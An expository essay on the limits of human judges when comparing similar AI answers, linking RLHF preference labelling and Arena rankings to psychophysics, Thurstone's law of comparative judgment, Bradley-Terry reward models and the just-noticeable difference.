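# Limits of human discrimination when judging similar AI answers

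## Why close answers are hard to rank

Developers of AI systems often measure quality by having a person read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture for a course on training language models, Lambert asks the audience to choose between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by ChatGPT with GPT-4o, both leading systems in February 2025. The choice would be easy if one system had written about a dog instead. But when both poems are competent and about a goldfish, readers will disagree about which is better, and a reader who compares them again a week later may well switch.

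In a pairwise comparison, a person, called the judge, picks the better of two answers. The quality gap is the difference in the answers' perceived quality. Judges are reliable when the gap is wide and become less so as it narrows. People also make mistakes when comparing weights, tones and lights that differ only slightly. Researchers in psychophysics, the study of how well people tell stimuli apart, have measured and modelled those mistakes since the nineteenth century.

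### What happens to a verdict

Companies publish little about how they collect such verdicts, but *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the process for Meta's chatbot and is still a good guide. The judge wrote a prompt, and two variants of the model answered it, with different randomness settings to make the answers less alike. The judge had to choose one, with no option to call a tie, and then say how much better it was: "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better / unsure". Judges followed separate guidelines for judging helpfulness and for judging safety.

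A preference label records which answer the judge chose and which the judge rejected. Developers use large numbers of these labels to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Training adjusts the reward model until chosen answers tend to score above rejected ones. The reward model has no separate definition of a good answer, so whatever it captures about quality comes from the labels. Meta's engineers then had the chatbot write several answers to each prompt and trained it on the highest-scoring ones. In later rounds they added reinforcement learning, which also pushes the chatbot towards high scores. A judge's choice between two similar paragraphs therefore affects how the chatbot writes for everyone.

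Much of a judge's uncertainty is lost when judgments become training data. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that early work at Anthropic let judges grade their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced the grade to a plain choice for training. Touvron and colleagues kept some of the uncertainty by requiring a wide margin between the two answers' scores when the judge had said "significantly better" and no margin for "negligibly better / unsure". Even so, an unsure judgment still entered training with a winner and a loser.

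Lambert also gives the usual reason for relying on comparisons, which is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. This argument is strong when one answer is good and the other bad, but weaker when both are good. The same book reproduces an example where ChatGPT prompted its user to choose between two replies that were "very close in content".

People also use verdicts of this kind to rank finished systems. The best-known ranking comes from Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes that A is better, B is better, they are tied, or both are bad (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote and uses the votes to build a public leaderboard.

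### Noise in a label

A label is noisy to the extent that it depends on something other than which answer the judge would find better overall. The judge may have skimmed the second answer, pressed the wrong button, or found a sentence glib that seemed clear the day before. Random errors in either direction tend to cancel out over many labels, but a consistent bias does not. If judges slightly favour whichever answer comes first, collecting more labels will not remove that bias. Two judges may also disagree because they want different things from an answer. This is not an error, but a single label looks the same in either case.

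A single judge's verdicts can be too noisy to show that a reward model has improved. In an experiment at Meta, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026, *CharacterFlywheel*) had three judges compare each pair of answers from a social chat product, trained reward models on the results, and measured how often the models agreed with human verdicts. Training seemed to make almost no difference when the models were compared with one judge picked at random. The untrained model agreed with that judge 59.0% of the time, and the trained versions between 58.9% and 60.2%. On pairs where all three judges agreed, the same training raised agreement from 66.8% to about 71%.

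Noise in the training labels did much less harm. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen verdict per pair did as well on the unanimous test pairs (71.0%) as one trained only on unanimous verdicts (70.9%), presumably because random errors cancelled out. This result calls for some caution because pairs on which three people agree are probably easier. The experiment also concerned how engaging an answer was, and Nie and colleagues warn that tasks with stricter standards of correctness may need cleaner labels.

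Rankings can depend on very few votes. According to MIT's *Study*, a news article about leaderboards, researchers removed two votes out of more than 57,000 on one platform and a different model came out on top. On another platform, which uses expert judges and better prompts, they had to remove 83 of 2,575 to change the leader. Many of the influential votes looked like user error, because the visitor had picked the answer that seemed clearly worse. Such errors matter when the top two systems are nearly tied, but not when the leader is far ahead.

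### Weber, Fechner and the lifted weights

In the early 1830s Ernst Heinrich Weber, a physiologist in Leipzig, asked people to compare weights. They judged more finely when they lifted the weights than when the weights rested on a supported hand, but either way they missed small differences that a balance would have detected. The smallest difference they could notice grew with the weights, a relationship now called Weber's law.

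Gustav Fechner, a physicist and philosopher in the same city, turned this into a research programme, which he set out in *Elements of Psychophysics* in 1860. He wanted to connect the measurable world with a person's private impression of it. Impressions cannot be measured directly, so one of his methods was to measure mistakes. He lifted pairs of weights thousands of times, noted which one felt heavier each time, and counted how often he was right. His verdict on the same two weights sometimes changed from one trial to the next. He was nearly always right when the difference was large, but as it shrank, the proportion of right answers fell towards one half, the rate expected from guessing.

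In the 1880s the American philosopher Charles Peirce and his student Joseph Jastrow tested whether there is a threshold below which people cannot perceive a difference. They used small differences in pressure, randomized the order of the trials, and required an answer even when the observer felt no difference. The answers were still right more often than chance allowed. Peirce and Jastrow concluded that reliability declines gradually as differences shrink, with no such threshold. A judge who says two things are the same may therefore still have a little information about which is greater. Judges can also contradict last week's verdict without having been careless either time.

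When people compare weights, the experimenter knows which is heavier and can mark each judgment right or wrong, but no such measurement exists for poems about goldfish or for most of what people ask of a chatbot. In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone showed how to analyze comparisons without one. His method uses the spread of impressions that a single item makes on different occasions, which he called its discriminal dispersion. Because of this method, results about lifted weights can be relevant to AI answers.

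### Better models, closer answers

This difficulty matters because the answers that judges compare have become more similar, as happened within a single project, Llama 2. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, with 5,561 in the first and 249,356 in the last. Touvron and colleagues report that over those batches the share of pairs that judges rated "negligibly better / unsure" increased "dramatically", while the share rated "significantly better" dropped. They attribute this to each batch drawing on better versions of the chatbot, so that judges increasingly had to choose between two answers of equally high quality.

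That is probably the main reason, but other things changed as well. Meta asked judges to start with simple prompts and move on to more complex ones. It also added new judges as the work grew and deliberately collected more long conversations. The average length of an example, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), rose from 547 in the first batch to 1,008 in the last, and the average answer rose from 159 to 259. Having nearly twice as much to read might well be enough alone to make a judge less sure.

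The answers are also close partly by design. A reward model trained only on an older chatbot's answers can quickly lose accuracy on a newer one's, so Meta kept collecting labels on answers from the latest versions. Lambert describes a general assumption in the field that the most useful comparisons are between answers from the current family of models. Both answers in a pair then improve together. Pairing each new answer with an old, bad one would make judging easier, but the labels would reveal little about the mistakes that the current model still makes.

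Figures more recent than Llama 2's show the same pattern. During the pre-launch phase of the Meta chat product, in the first half of 2024, Nie and colleagues had judges compare each new version with the one before. The judges preferred the new version between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time. At the low end, that is 502 votes to 498 in a thousand comparisons. Across rival companies, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the top four models on Arena were within 25 points of each other in March 2026, compared with a spread of about 97 points a year earlier. Arena's points work much like chess ratings, and under the usual chess formula a 97-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of decisive comparisons and a 25-point lead to about 54%.

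Averages like these don't show how close the two answers in each comparison are. Two systems can split their comparisons evenly because their answers are nearly equal every time, or because each is plainly better on half of the questions, in which case no single comparison is hard. The most direct recent evidence on the gap within each pair is *The State of HUMAINE*, from Prolific, a company that recruits people for research. In its study, members of the public in Britain and the United States talk to two anonymous models and say which they prefer. The data up to June 2026 include 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models. Prolific finds that as the models have become more alike in strength, more contests are near ties on substance, which surface features then decide. The share of contests decided this way has gradually risen from 6.6% towards 9%. An AI system scored the substance and surface of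 the conversations, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

Two answers can tie because both are bad, but this is becoming less common among strong models. In the talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Gostev (2026) found that visitors to Arena once rejected both answers in roughly 17–20% of votes on contests between the top 25 models, and now do so in about 9%. The typical hard case is increasingly like the goldfish example, where the judge would have been content with either answer alone.

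Another possible explanation is that the judges have got worse, since bored or hurried judges would also produce more near-even splits. Chen and colleagues tested this for an earlier period, using 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of Arena models that never change. Visitors did grow harder to please. In fourteen pairs that Arena showed often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But the share of ties stayed the same, and through 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. That share should have drifted towards one half if the judges had become less attentive. Their ability to tell the same two models apart therefore looks steady over that period, though nothing comparable covers 2025 and 2026.

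The situation resembles Fechner's, with an observer who stays much the same while the difference keeps shrinking. The classical work makes fairly definite predictions for this case. Judges should contradict themselves on close pairs, more often as the gap closes, and they should also agree with each other less and take longer to decide. If Weber's regularity carries over, two excellent answers should need a larger gap between them than two mediocre ones before anyone notices it. Some of these predictions may not hold for AI answers, which have many qualities where a weight has one, and which can be equally good while having hardly a sentence in common. The open questions are which errors the classical results predict for close pairs of AI answers, and whether judges make them.

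## Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Unlike Fechner's method for weights, a method for poems has to work from people's verdicts alone. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone started from the fact that people sometimes give different verdicts when they compare the same two things twice. He wrote that the just-noticeable difference is "contingent on the fact that an observer is not consistent". A perfectly consistent observer would give the same verdict every time, however small the difference, and would have no threshold to measure. Thurstone inferred that the impression a thing makes must fluctuate, and he used the size of that fluctuation as the unit for measuring how far apart two impressions are.

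### Impressions that vary

Before judging starts, someone has to name the attribute to compare, such as weight, the excellence of handwriting, or anything else that one item can have more of than another. When a judge inspects an item, something happens that makes it seem to have a certain amount of the attribute. Thurstone called this the discriminal process, which could now be called an impression. He declined to say whether it was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical, because his mathematics did not depend on the answer.

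The same item makes different impressions at different times. The most common impression marks the item's place on the scale, called its scale value and written S. The discriminal deviation is the distance of a particular impression above or below S. The standard deviation of an item's impressions is its discriminal dispersion, written σ. A goldfish poem with a strange joke might delight a reader one day and irritate the same reader the next, so it would have a larger dispersion than a plainer poem that makes much the same impression each time.

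This scale has no natural unit. Thurstone defined its spacing so that each item's impressions form a normal distribution, or bell curve. For a single judge, the normal curve is therefore part of the scale's definition, not an empirical finding. The definition can still fail, because the distance between two items must be the same whichever third item serves as the reference. *Psychophysical Analysis* reports that a simpler spacing rule failed this check, while the normal curve passed it in most of Thurstone's experiments, though not for certain stimuli. He later called that paper his best contribution to psychology in *The Measurement of Value*.

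### From two impressions to one verdict

A judge comparing two items forms an impression of each, a for item 1 and b for item 2, and picks the item with the higher one. Item 1 therefore wins when a − b is positive, and item 2 wins when it is negative. To predict how often item 1 wins, we need to know how a − b varies from one occasion to the next.

Its average is S₁ − S₂, which for two AI answers is the quality gap. On any one occasion it misses that average by d₁ − d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the two discriminal deviations. Squaring the miss gives d₁² + d₂² − 2d₁d₂. Over many occasions, d₁² averages σ₁² and d₂² averages σ₂². The product d₁d₂ averages rσ₁σ₂, where r is the correlation between the deviations, a measure of how far the two impressions tend to be high or low together. Taking the square root gives the standard deviation of a − b, the comparison noise:

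√(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

The difference also follows a bell curve. If the deviations are independent and each is measured in units of its own dispersion, pairs of deviations plotted as points on a plane form a round cloud, because the product of two bell curves depends only on the distance from the centre. The cloud's profile is a bell curve when viewed along either axis, and because the cloud is round, it has the same profile from every direction. Taking the difference between the two deviations amounts to viewing the cloud from a slanted direction. Correlation of the usual kind stretches the cloud into an oval, but its profiles are still bell curves.

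Item 1 wins whenever a − b is above zero. Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, work through the remaining step. The probability of a win is Φ(quality gap ÷ comparison noise), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. An experimenter knows the share of wins and wants the gap, so the calculation has to run backwards. Let x₁₂ be the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the observed share, which is 0 for 50%, 0.67 for 75% and 1.28 for 90%. Then:

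S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Unlike the older laws, the law of comparative judgment contains no physical units such as grams. Weber's law relates physical magnitude to how often people confuse two things, and Fechner's relates physical magnitude to perceived magnitude. Thurstone's relates perceived magnitude to confusion, without reference to physical magnitude. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone concluded that there is therefore no standard by which a judgment could be correct. The shares that go into his equation are "merely proportions of similar judgments".

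### The five cases

The equation can't be solved without further assumptions because there are always more unknowns than equations. Each item has an unknown scale value and dispersion, and each pair has an unknown correlation, so each new pair adds an unknown along with an equation. Thurstone described five cases, each with more assumptions and easier arithmetic than the one before.

Case I concerns one judge who compares every pair many times. It assumes that the correlation r is the same for all pairs. A solution then requires at least five items, which give ten equations for nine unknowns.

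Case II applies the same equation to a group in which each judge compares each pair once, so the win rate comes from different people rather than from one person's repeated judgments, as in Case I. The bell curve, which was a matter of definition for one judge, becomes an assumption about the amounts of excellence that several hundred people see in an essay. Thurstone thought this assumption was probably safe for weights and less certain for handwriting or compositions. He was willing to make it so long as the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features. Under Case II, the dispersion combines the variation in each judge's own perceptions with differences between judges, including differences of taste.

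*Paired Comparison Methods* (Bramley, 2007), a review of how British exam boards compare candidates' work, explains that differences in severity between judges cancel out. A severe judge who sees every script as worse by the same amount subtracts that amount from both sides, and so reaches the same verdict as a lenient judge.

Case III assumes that r is zero. Thurstone noted that r can be positive when a judge in a generous mood sees both specimens as better than usual, and negative when a fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse by contrast. He expected contrast to be slight for complicated things such as handwriting and children's drawings, so he thought it safe to assume zero for them. That assumption may be less safe for two AI answers that share most of their wording, where a high r would reduce the comparison noise.

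Case IV also assumes that the dispersions differ only moderately, preferably by a tenth to a half of the first one. The comparison noise is then close to 0.707(σ₁ + σ₂), so a simple sum can replace the square root. With dispersions of 1 and 1.5, this approximation gives 1.77, while the full formula gives 1.80. Thurstone expected Case IV to be the most useful version of the law.

Case V makes all the dispersions equal. If the common dispersion is the unit of length, the noise is the square root of 2, and the law becomes:

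S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 x₁₂

Thurstone recommended this version for "rather coarse scaling" and warned against assuming equal dispersions without a test. Bramley says Thurstone still seems to have used this version more than any other, and Tsukida and Gupta call it the most popular simplification.

Suppose that answer 1 beats answer 2 in 64 of 100 comparisons. In a normal distribution, 64% lies below a point 0.358 standard deviations above the mean, so x₁₂ is 0.358 and the quality gap is 1.4142 × 0.358, or about 0.51 dispersions. The typical impressions of the two answers therefore differ by about half the spread of impressions of either one. With only 100 comparisons, sampling error alone means the gap could be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.88 dispersions.

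The figure also depends on the dispersions being equal. If answer 2 had twice the dispersion of answer 1, the noise would be 2.24 times answer 1's dispersion, and the same 64 wins would imply a gap of 0.80 times answer 1's dispersion. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* illustrates this with three handwriting specimens, each with 1.5 times the dispersion of the one before. The second specimen is above the first by an amount equal to the first's dispersion, and the third is above the second by an amount equal to the second's. Judges should prefer the second to the first 71% of the time, and the third to the second equally often, even though the second gap is 1.5 times as large. Thurstone thought equal dispersions were a fair assumption for weights that look and feel alike, but unlikely for English compositions.

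Thurstone also supplied a test, in which the experimenter calculates x for every item against one reference item, does the same with another reference item, and plots the first set of values against the second. A straight line supports the bell curve, and a slope of one supports equal dispersions. The test requires a stable set of items that judges compare repeatedly.

### Bradley-Terry and reward models

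Most current work on AI answers uses a close relative of Case V, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that answer 1 wins as

1 / (1 + e^−(S₁ − S₂))

This is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve much like the one the normal distribution produces. It is easier to invert, because the score difference equals the logarithm of the odds of winning. For 64 wins and 36 losses, the difference is ln(64/36), or 0.58.

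Tsukida and Gupta show that the Bradley-Terry model follows from Thurstone's account if each impression has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, because the difference between two such impressions has a logistic distribution. The table compares the two models with equal comparison noise.

| Share of verdicts for answer 1 | Case V gap, in dispersions | Bradley-Terry gap, in log odds | Bradley-Terry gap, in dispersions |
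|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 64% | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| 75% | 0.95 | 1.10 | 0.86 |
| 90% | 1.81 | 2.20 | 1.71 |
| 99% | 3.29 | 4.60 | 3.58 |

Bradley-Terry gives somewhat smaller gaps than Thurstone's model for close pairs and larger ones for lopsided pairs, but the choice of curve rarely matters much. Andrich showed in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling* that, with the logistic curve, Case V estimates scale values with the same equation as the Rasch model, a standard way of scoring educational tests.

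Lambert describes the standard reward model as a Bradley-Terry model whose scores come from a neural network. For each preference label, the difference between the two answers' scores gives a predicted probability that the chosen answer wins. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model gives answer 1 a 64% chance, the penalty is 0.45 when the judge chooses answer 1 and 1.02 when the judge chooses answer 2. Over many verdicts that split 64 to 36, the average penalty is lowest when the model predicts exactly 64%. In principle, the inconsistency of the labels is useful because it shows how large the gap between the scores should be. If every judge always chose answer 1, the best-fitting gap would have no upper limit.

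In practice no one has a hundred verdicts on the pair. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) contrast reward models with Arena, where 130 systems had been compared more than 1.7 million times, with over 26,000 comparisons per system on average. Those votes are enough to estimate each system's score directly. An answer in a training set usually appears in a single comparison, so a reward model has to estimate the answer's score from features shared with other answers.

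Single verdicts also don't show where the noise comes from. In Sun and colleagues' derivation for preference labels, each judge's verdict on a pair is fixed, and chance enters only because judges have different biases and the developer draws one judge at random. This is Case II with a logistic curve, and taken literally it means that no judge would ever reverse a verdict. Sun and colleagues point out that the same equation follows from other assumptions about the source of the randomness. Exactly the same data can therefore come from a judge who wavers or from a panel whose members disagree.

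Reward models also inherit the assumption of constant noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry as a special case of a broader model. In this special case, the noise in the score difference has the same scale for every pair. A standard reward model therefore cannot represent one answer as more ambiguous than another. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes giving each answer a distribution of possible rewards, which restores something like Thurstone's separate dispersions.

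Sun and colleagues argue that such refinements may not be needed, since a reward model only has to put the answers in the right order. This argument is persuasive when a developer uses the scores to pick the best of several answers, but less so for reinforcement learning, which also depends on the size of the scores. It is only partly reassuring for close pairs, because noise in the verdicts is most likely to reverse their order.

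### Whether the law fits written answers

Applying the law to AI answers takes an argument with several premises:

1. Judges place the answers on a single scale of quality, and they share that scale.
2. Impressions of each answer follow a normal distribution, and the deviations of the two answers are independent.
3. The dispersions stay stable while the judging goes on.
4. The judge picks whichever answer makes the better impression.

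If all four hold, win rates reveal quality gaps, and quality gaps predict win rates for pairs that no one has compared yet.

Thurstone meant the law to cover writing. He presented Case V as the missing theory behind Edward Thorndike's handwriting scale, and thought it might be adequate for rough measurement with Milo Hillegas's scale for English compositions. His best-documented trial outside the laboratory measured the seriousness of crimes. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, Thurstone asked 266 students to underline the worse offence in each of the 171 possible pairs of 19 offences. He used the results to estimate a scale value and a dispersion for each offence, then calculated the percentages the law predicted from these estimates. For seduction against forgery, the law predicted 83% and the observed figure was 82%. Some other predictions missed by 6 or 7 percentage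 points, and a few by 8 or 9.

The model fits the 171 percentages well for one with 38 estimated numbers. This shows that a scale can describe a group's verdicts on something no instrument measures. But Thurstone called the step from one judge to a group "a weak point in the argument". The name of a crime also takes a second to read, whereas two AI answers may take several minutes.

The single scale is probably the hardest premise to defend. Thurstone wrote in *The Measurement of Psychological Value* (1929) that a measurement describes only one attribute of a thing, and counting a table's legs does not describe the table. The quality of an AI answer includes its accuracy, clarity and tone. To place answers on one scale, judges would have to weigh these in the same way for every pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a single score and the absence of judge effects among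 the assumptions of Bradley-Terry reward models, and adds that real data often violate such assumptions.

The other premises are also open to doubt. Thurstone suspected that practice makes dispersions smaller. Two lights look about as bright to a trained observer as to a beginner, but the trained observer tells them apart more reliably. If the same happens with AI answers, a judge's dispersions may be smaller by the hundredth verdict than at the first. Bramley adds that judges probably remember scripts they have already read, which would make successive comparisons less independent than the model requires.

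### The dispute over marking essays

Educators have compared texts this way for longer than people in any other field, and they call the method comparative judgement. British exam boards have used it since the 1990s to check that grades from different boards are equivalent, and some researchers now want it to replace ordinary marking. Typically, teachers or examiners read two essays, choose the better one, and repeat this with other pairs until there are enough judgements to score each essay with a Bradley-Terry model.

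Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, argue that supporters of the method treat its psychology superficially. Supporters say that people are better at comparing than at scoring, but they seldom cite more than Thurstone and the psychologist Donald Laming. Laming wrote that all judgments are comparisons, but supporters tend to leave out his further claim that such judgments are "little better than ordinal", meaning that they give an order and hardly any distances. Thurstone tested the law on items that a person can take in almost at once, such as short statements and handwriting samples, and not on anything like an exam essay. With long texts, a judge may have to compare the second with a memory of the first, or fall back on a private standard, which comparison was supposed to make unnecessary.

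Some supporters answer that the method works regardless of the psychology behind it. Kelly and colleagues reply that it is inconsistent to cite a theory as the justification and then call its details irrelevant.

A guide to the method, *Comparative judgement in education research* (Jones and Davies, 2023), lends their complaint some support. It attributes to Thurstone the assumption that people make relative judgments consistently. His 1927 paper instead starts from the observation that these judgments are inconsistent, and he could not have measured distances without that inconsistency.

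Kelly and colleagues also criticise what they call the "intrinsic validity" argument, that the results must be valid because they pool experts' views. They ask who counts as an expert, and why researchers discard judges who disagree with the rest if the variety of expert opinion is supposed to be a strength. In one of their examples, students and teachers separately judged reports of a chemistry experiment. The students favoured factual recall, while the teachers favoured scientific explanation. Both groups produced highly reliable scales (0.893 and 0.874), so consistent verdicts can show that a group shares a scale without showing that it is the intended one.

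Jones and Inglis (2023) replied in *The validity of comparative judgement*, a post on a university blog. They agreed that intrinsic validity would be a poor basis for reform but objected to being cited as believers in it. They wrote that their research group had spent years testing validity, which would have been pointless if they had taken it for granted. Scores from comparisons had correlated positively, and often highly, with scores from marking schemes. In secondary school mathematics, students' numeracy predicted their scores but their writing skill did not, though in primary school both did. People who had not studied mathematics since the age of 16 judged mathematical work unreliably, which suggests that expertise affects the result.

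This is a good answer on validity, but it mostly doesn't address the complaint about psychology. Most of the evidence also comes from comparing pieces of work that differ widely in quality. Jones and Davies tell researchers to use varied material because larger differences make the decisions easier, and two answers from the same chatbot offer very little of that variation. Correlations can be high across a whole class of students even when verdicts on essays of similar quality are nearly random. Kelly and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that individual examiners probably cannot distinguish between scripts within a small range of marks.

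### Verdicts that go in circles

Anyone can test the assumption of a single scale without knowing which answer is better. Suppose A beats B in 64% of comparisons and B beats C in 64%. Under Case V, each gap is 0.51 dispersions and the two add up to 1.01, so A should beat C about 76% of the time. Unequal dispersions can change that percentage, but A must still win more than half the comparisons, so a lasting majority for C over A would contradict the assumption.

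One circle in single verdicts is much weaker evidence, because noise also produces circles. If three answers are equally good and every verdict is a coin toss, two of the eight possible outcomes are circular, or 25%. With the gaps in the example, the rate is still about 20%. It drops to between 1% and 2% if A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C equally often. Judges comparing close answers should therefore often contradict themselves in this way, even if they have one perfectly stable scale.

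Circular preferences that persist when comparisons are repeated can arise when a judge considers several qualities. Suppose three answers rank A, B, C for accuracy, B, C, A for clarity, and C, A, B for tone. A judge who prefers whichever answer is better on two of the three qualities will always choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. A panel's majority choices can form the same circle even if every member is consistent, when a third of the judges care only about accuracy, a third only about clarity, and a third only about tone.

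Thurstone's crime data contain a mild conflict of this sort. When students compared homicide directly with rape, 56% called homicide more serious, but the scale, which also drew on comparisons with the other 17 offences, placed rape higher. Thurstone thought this might merely reflect unreliable data. If opinion were evenly split, a sample of 266 students would still produce a majority at least that large, in either direction, about one time in twenty.

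*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) gives a formal test of whether comparison data fit a model in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores. Case V and Bradley-Terry are both models of this kind. The test finds the scores that best fit the data, measures how far the observed win rates lie from the ones those scores predict, and rejects the model if the distance is too large to be explained by chance. When every item is compared with every other, the smallest departure that such a test can reliably detect shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per pair, so detecting a departure half as large takes four times as many comparisons.

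Published tests of this kind on people's verdicts about AI answers are hard to find, and ordinary preference labels cannot be used to run one. When each answer appears in only one pair, the verdicts cannot form a circle, and any set of win rates fits a single scale perfectly. A test would need a few answers to the same prompt, with every pair of them judged many times.

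## The just-noticeable difference and the curve behind it

Case V of Thurstone's law gives a probability of winning for every quality gap. Psychophysicists were drawing curves of such probabilities from data well before Thurstone explained their shape. After repeated comparisons like Fechner's, the experimenter plots how often the judge picked the first weight at each difference in weight. The curve through these points is the psychometric function.

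### Reading the curve

If the horizontal axis shows how much heavier the first weight is, with negative numbers when it is lighter, the curve climbs from near 0% on the left to near 100% on the right. At the midpoint, the judge picks each weight half the time. For an unbiased judge, the midpoint is where the weights are equal, but for a judge who favours whichever item comes first, it is where the first weight is somewhat lighter. A steep slope around the midpoint means that a small change in the weight difference has a large effect on the verdicts, or in Thurstone's terms, that there is little comparison noise.

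When experimenters know which item is greater, they usually plot the share of correct answers against the size of the difference. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, a guide to fitting these curves, write this version as

share correct = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x)

Here x is the size of the difference, and F is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. One parameter sets its position along the axis, and another sets its slope. The guess rate, γ, is the share of correct answers when there is no difference, which is one half with two options. The lapse rate, λ, is the share of wrong answers that remains however large the difference is. Judges who lapse still have an even chance of choosing correctly, so a λ of 2% means that they lapsed on about 4% of trials. Thurstone's model also has this form, with λ = 0 and F(x) = 2Φ(x ÷ comparison noise) − 1. Halfway up its curve, where F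 is one half, the judge is right 75% of the time.

Lapses are rare in a good experiment, but they can distort the result badly. Wichmann and Hill describe an observer who has finished 299 of 300 trials without a mistake in the easiest block, then blinks on the last trial, which is in that block, and guesses wrong. If the fitted curve has to reach 100%, that one trial cuts its slope from 1.045 to 0.560. The original curve makes a mistake on such an easy trial almost impossible, and the fit can make it more likely only by flattening the whole curve. When Wichmann and Hill let the lapse rate, λ, take any value up to 6%, the mistake hardly changed the slope. The Bradley-Terry formula has no lapse rate either, so a slip on an obviously unequal pair changes a reward model's scores more than a slip on a close one.

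Even careful observers make some of these mistakes. In *Contrast discrimination*, Solomon (2007) estimated how often five people, including Solomon, pressed the wrong button when judging striped patterns on a screen. Four had error rates between 0.2% and 4.8%. The fifth had a rate of 9.5% and admitted to answering before trials had ended, so Solomon discarded that person's data. Wichmann and Hill write that an observer with a lapse rate above 6% needs "extra encouragement, or possibly replacement".

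### Why 75 per cent

Thurstone's *The Phi Gamma Hypothesis* defines the just-noticeable difference, or JND, as the difference at which a judge picks the greater item 75% of the time. It is one point on the curve, not a boundary between differences that people notice and differences that they miss. The 75% figure is a natural choice because it is halfway between guessing and perfection, but it is still a convention. ASA Standards' *differential threshold*, an entry in an acoustics glossary, requires only "a specified fraction of trials". Thurstone also restated Weber's law for any fixed proportion of correct answers except 0 and 100%.

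Other experimenters have used other points. Solomon's observers chose among four patterns, so guessing would be correct 25% of the time, and the threshold was set at 62% correct. Isoranta, Blåsten and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical framework for perception-driven parameter choice in image denoising*, asked people whether two images had the same or different levels of noise, and put the JND where half of the replies were "same". A JND therefore means little unless the reader knows the percentage and the question used to measure it. Moving the point from 75% to 80% would make every JND in Thurstone's model about a quarter larger, even if people's eyesight and judgment stayed the same.

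Under Case V, two AI answers one JND apart (a 75% share) differ in quality by about 0.95 dispersions, slightly less than the spread of impressions of either answer.

Model rankings often use the Elo scale, which comes from chess. On this scale, the odds that the higher-rated model wins are 10^(gap/400), where gap is the difference in ratings. A 75% share of wins means odds of three to one, so the JND is 400 × log₁₀ 3, or about 191 points. A gap of 35 points gives a 55% share. The table converts between the two scales by matching the shares.

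| Gap in JNDs (Case V) | Share of verdicts for the better answer | Elo gap with the same share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.10 | 53% | 19 |
| 0.19 | 55% | 35 |
| 0.50 | 63% | 94 |
| 1 | 75% | 191 |
| 2 | 91% | 405 |

The 25 points that separated Arena's top four models in March 2026 are therefore about an eighth of a JND, but only on average over many prompts.

Response bias can also be measured in JNDs. A judge who picks the first answer 55% of the time when both are equally good has a bias of 0.19 JNDs. If the better answer always comes second and is better by less than 0.19 JNDs, this judge will pick the worse answer more often than not.

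### A cliff or a slope

A threshold could also be a literal cutoff, below which a difference makes no impression at all. Fechner and Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, held roughly this view. According to *On Errors of Observation*, by the American psychologist James Cattell, they maintained that when two sensations differ by less than the threshold "there is no difference in consciousness". Cattell disagreed, thinking that ordinary errors of perception, memory and comparison were enough to explain the mistakes. He also worked out that comparing two magnitudes should multiply the error of perceiving one by nearly the square root of two, the factor that later appeared in Case V.

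High-threshold theory is the modern version of the idea of a sharp cutoff. It holds that the judge either detects the difference or guesses with no information. The main alternative, signal detection theory, is similar to Thurstone's account of noisy impressions. Under this theory, a small difference makes one verdict slightly more likely, even when the judge is not aware of the difference.

The S-shaped curve is compatible with a sharp threshold if the threshold varies from moment to moment, so that a given difference exceeds it on only some trials. At the 75% point, the judge would notice the difference on half of the trials and guess correctly on half of the rest. Signal detection theory gives the same 75% without any guessing. Peirce and Jastrow found that people do better than chance even when they feel no difference, which counts against a sharp threshold, but a determined supporter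 could answer that their observers reported their own sensations poorly.

A better test looks at people's second choices when their first is wrong. In high-threshold theory, people make a mistake only after failing to detect anything, so their second choice should be a guess. In signal detection theory, people make a mistake when noise makes a wrong item seem strongest. The right item will still tend to seem stronger than the remaining ones, so the second choice should beat chance.

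Solomon recounts the original experiment, which Swets, Tanner and Birdsall published in 1961. Observers said which of four moments contained a faint visual target, then gave a second choice. The second choices were better than chance.

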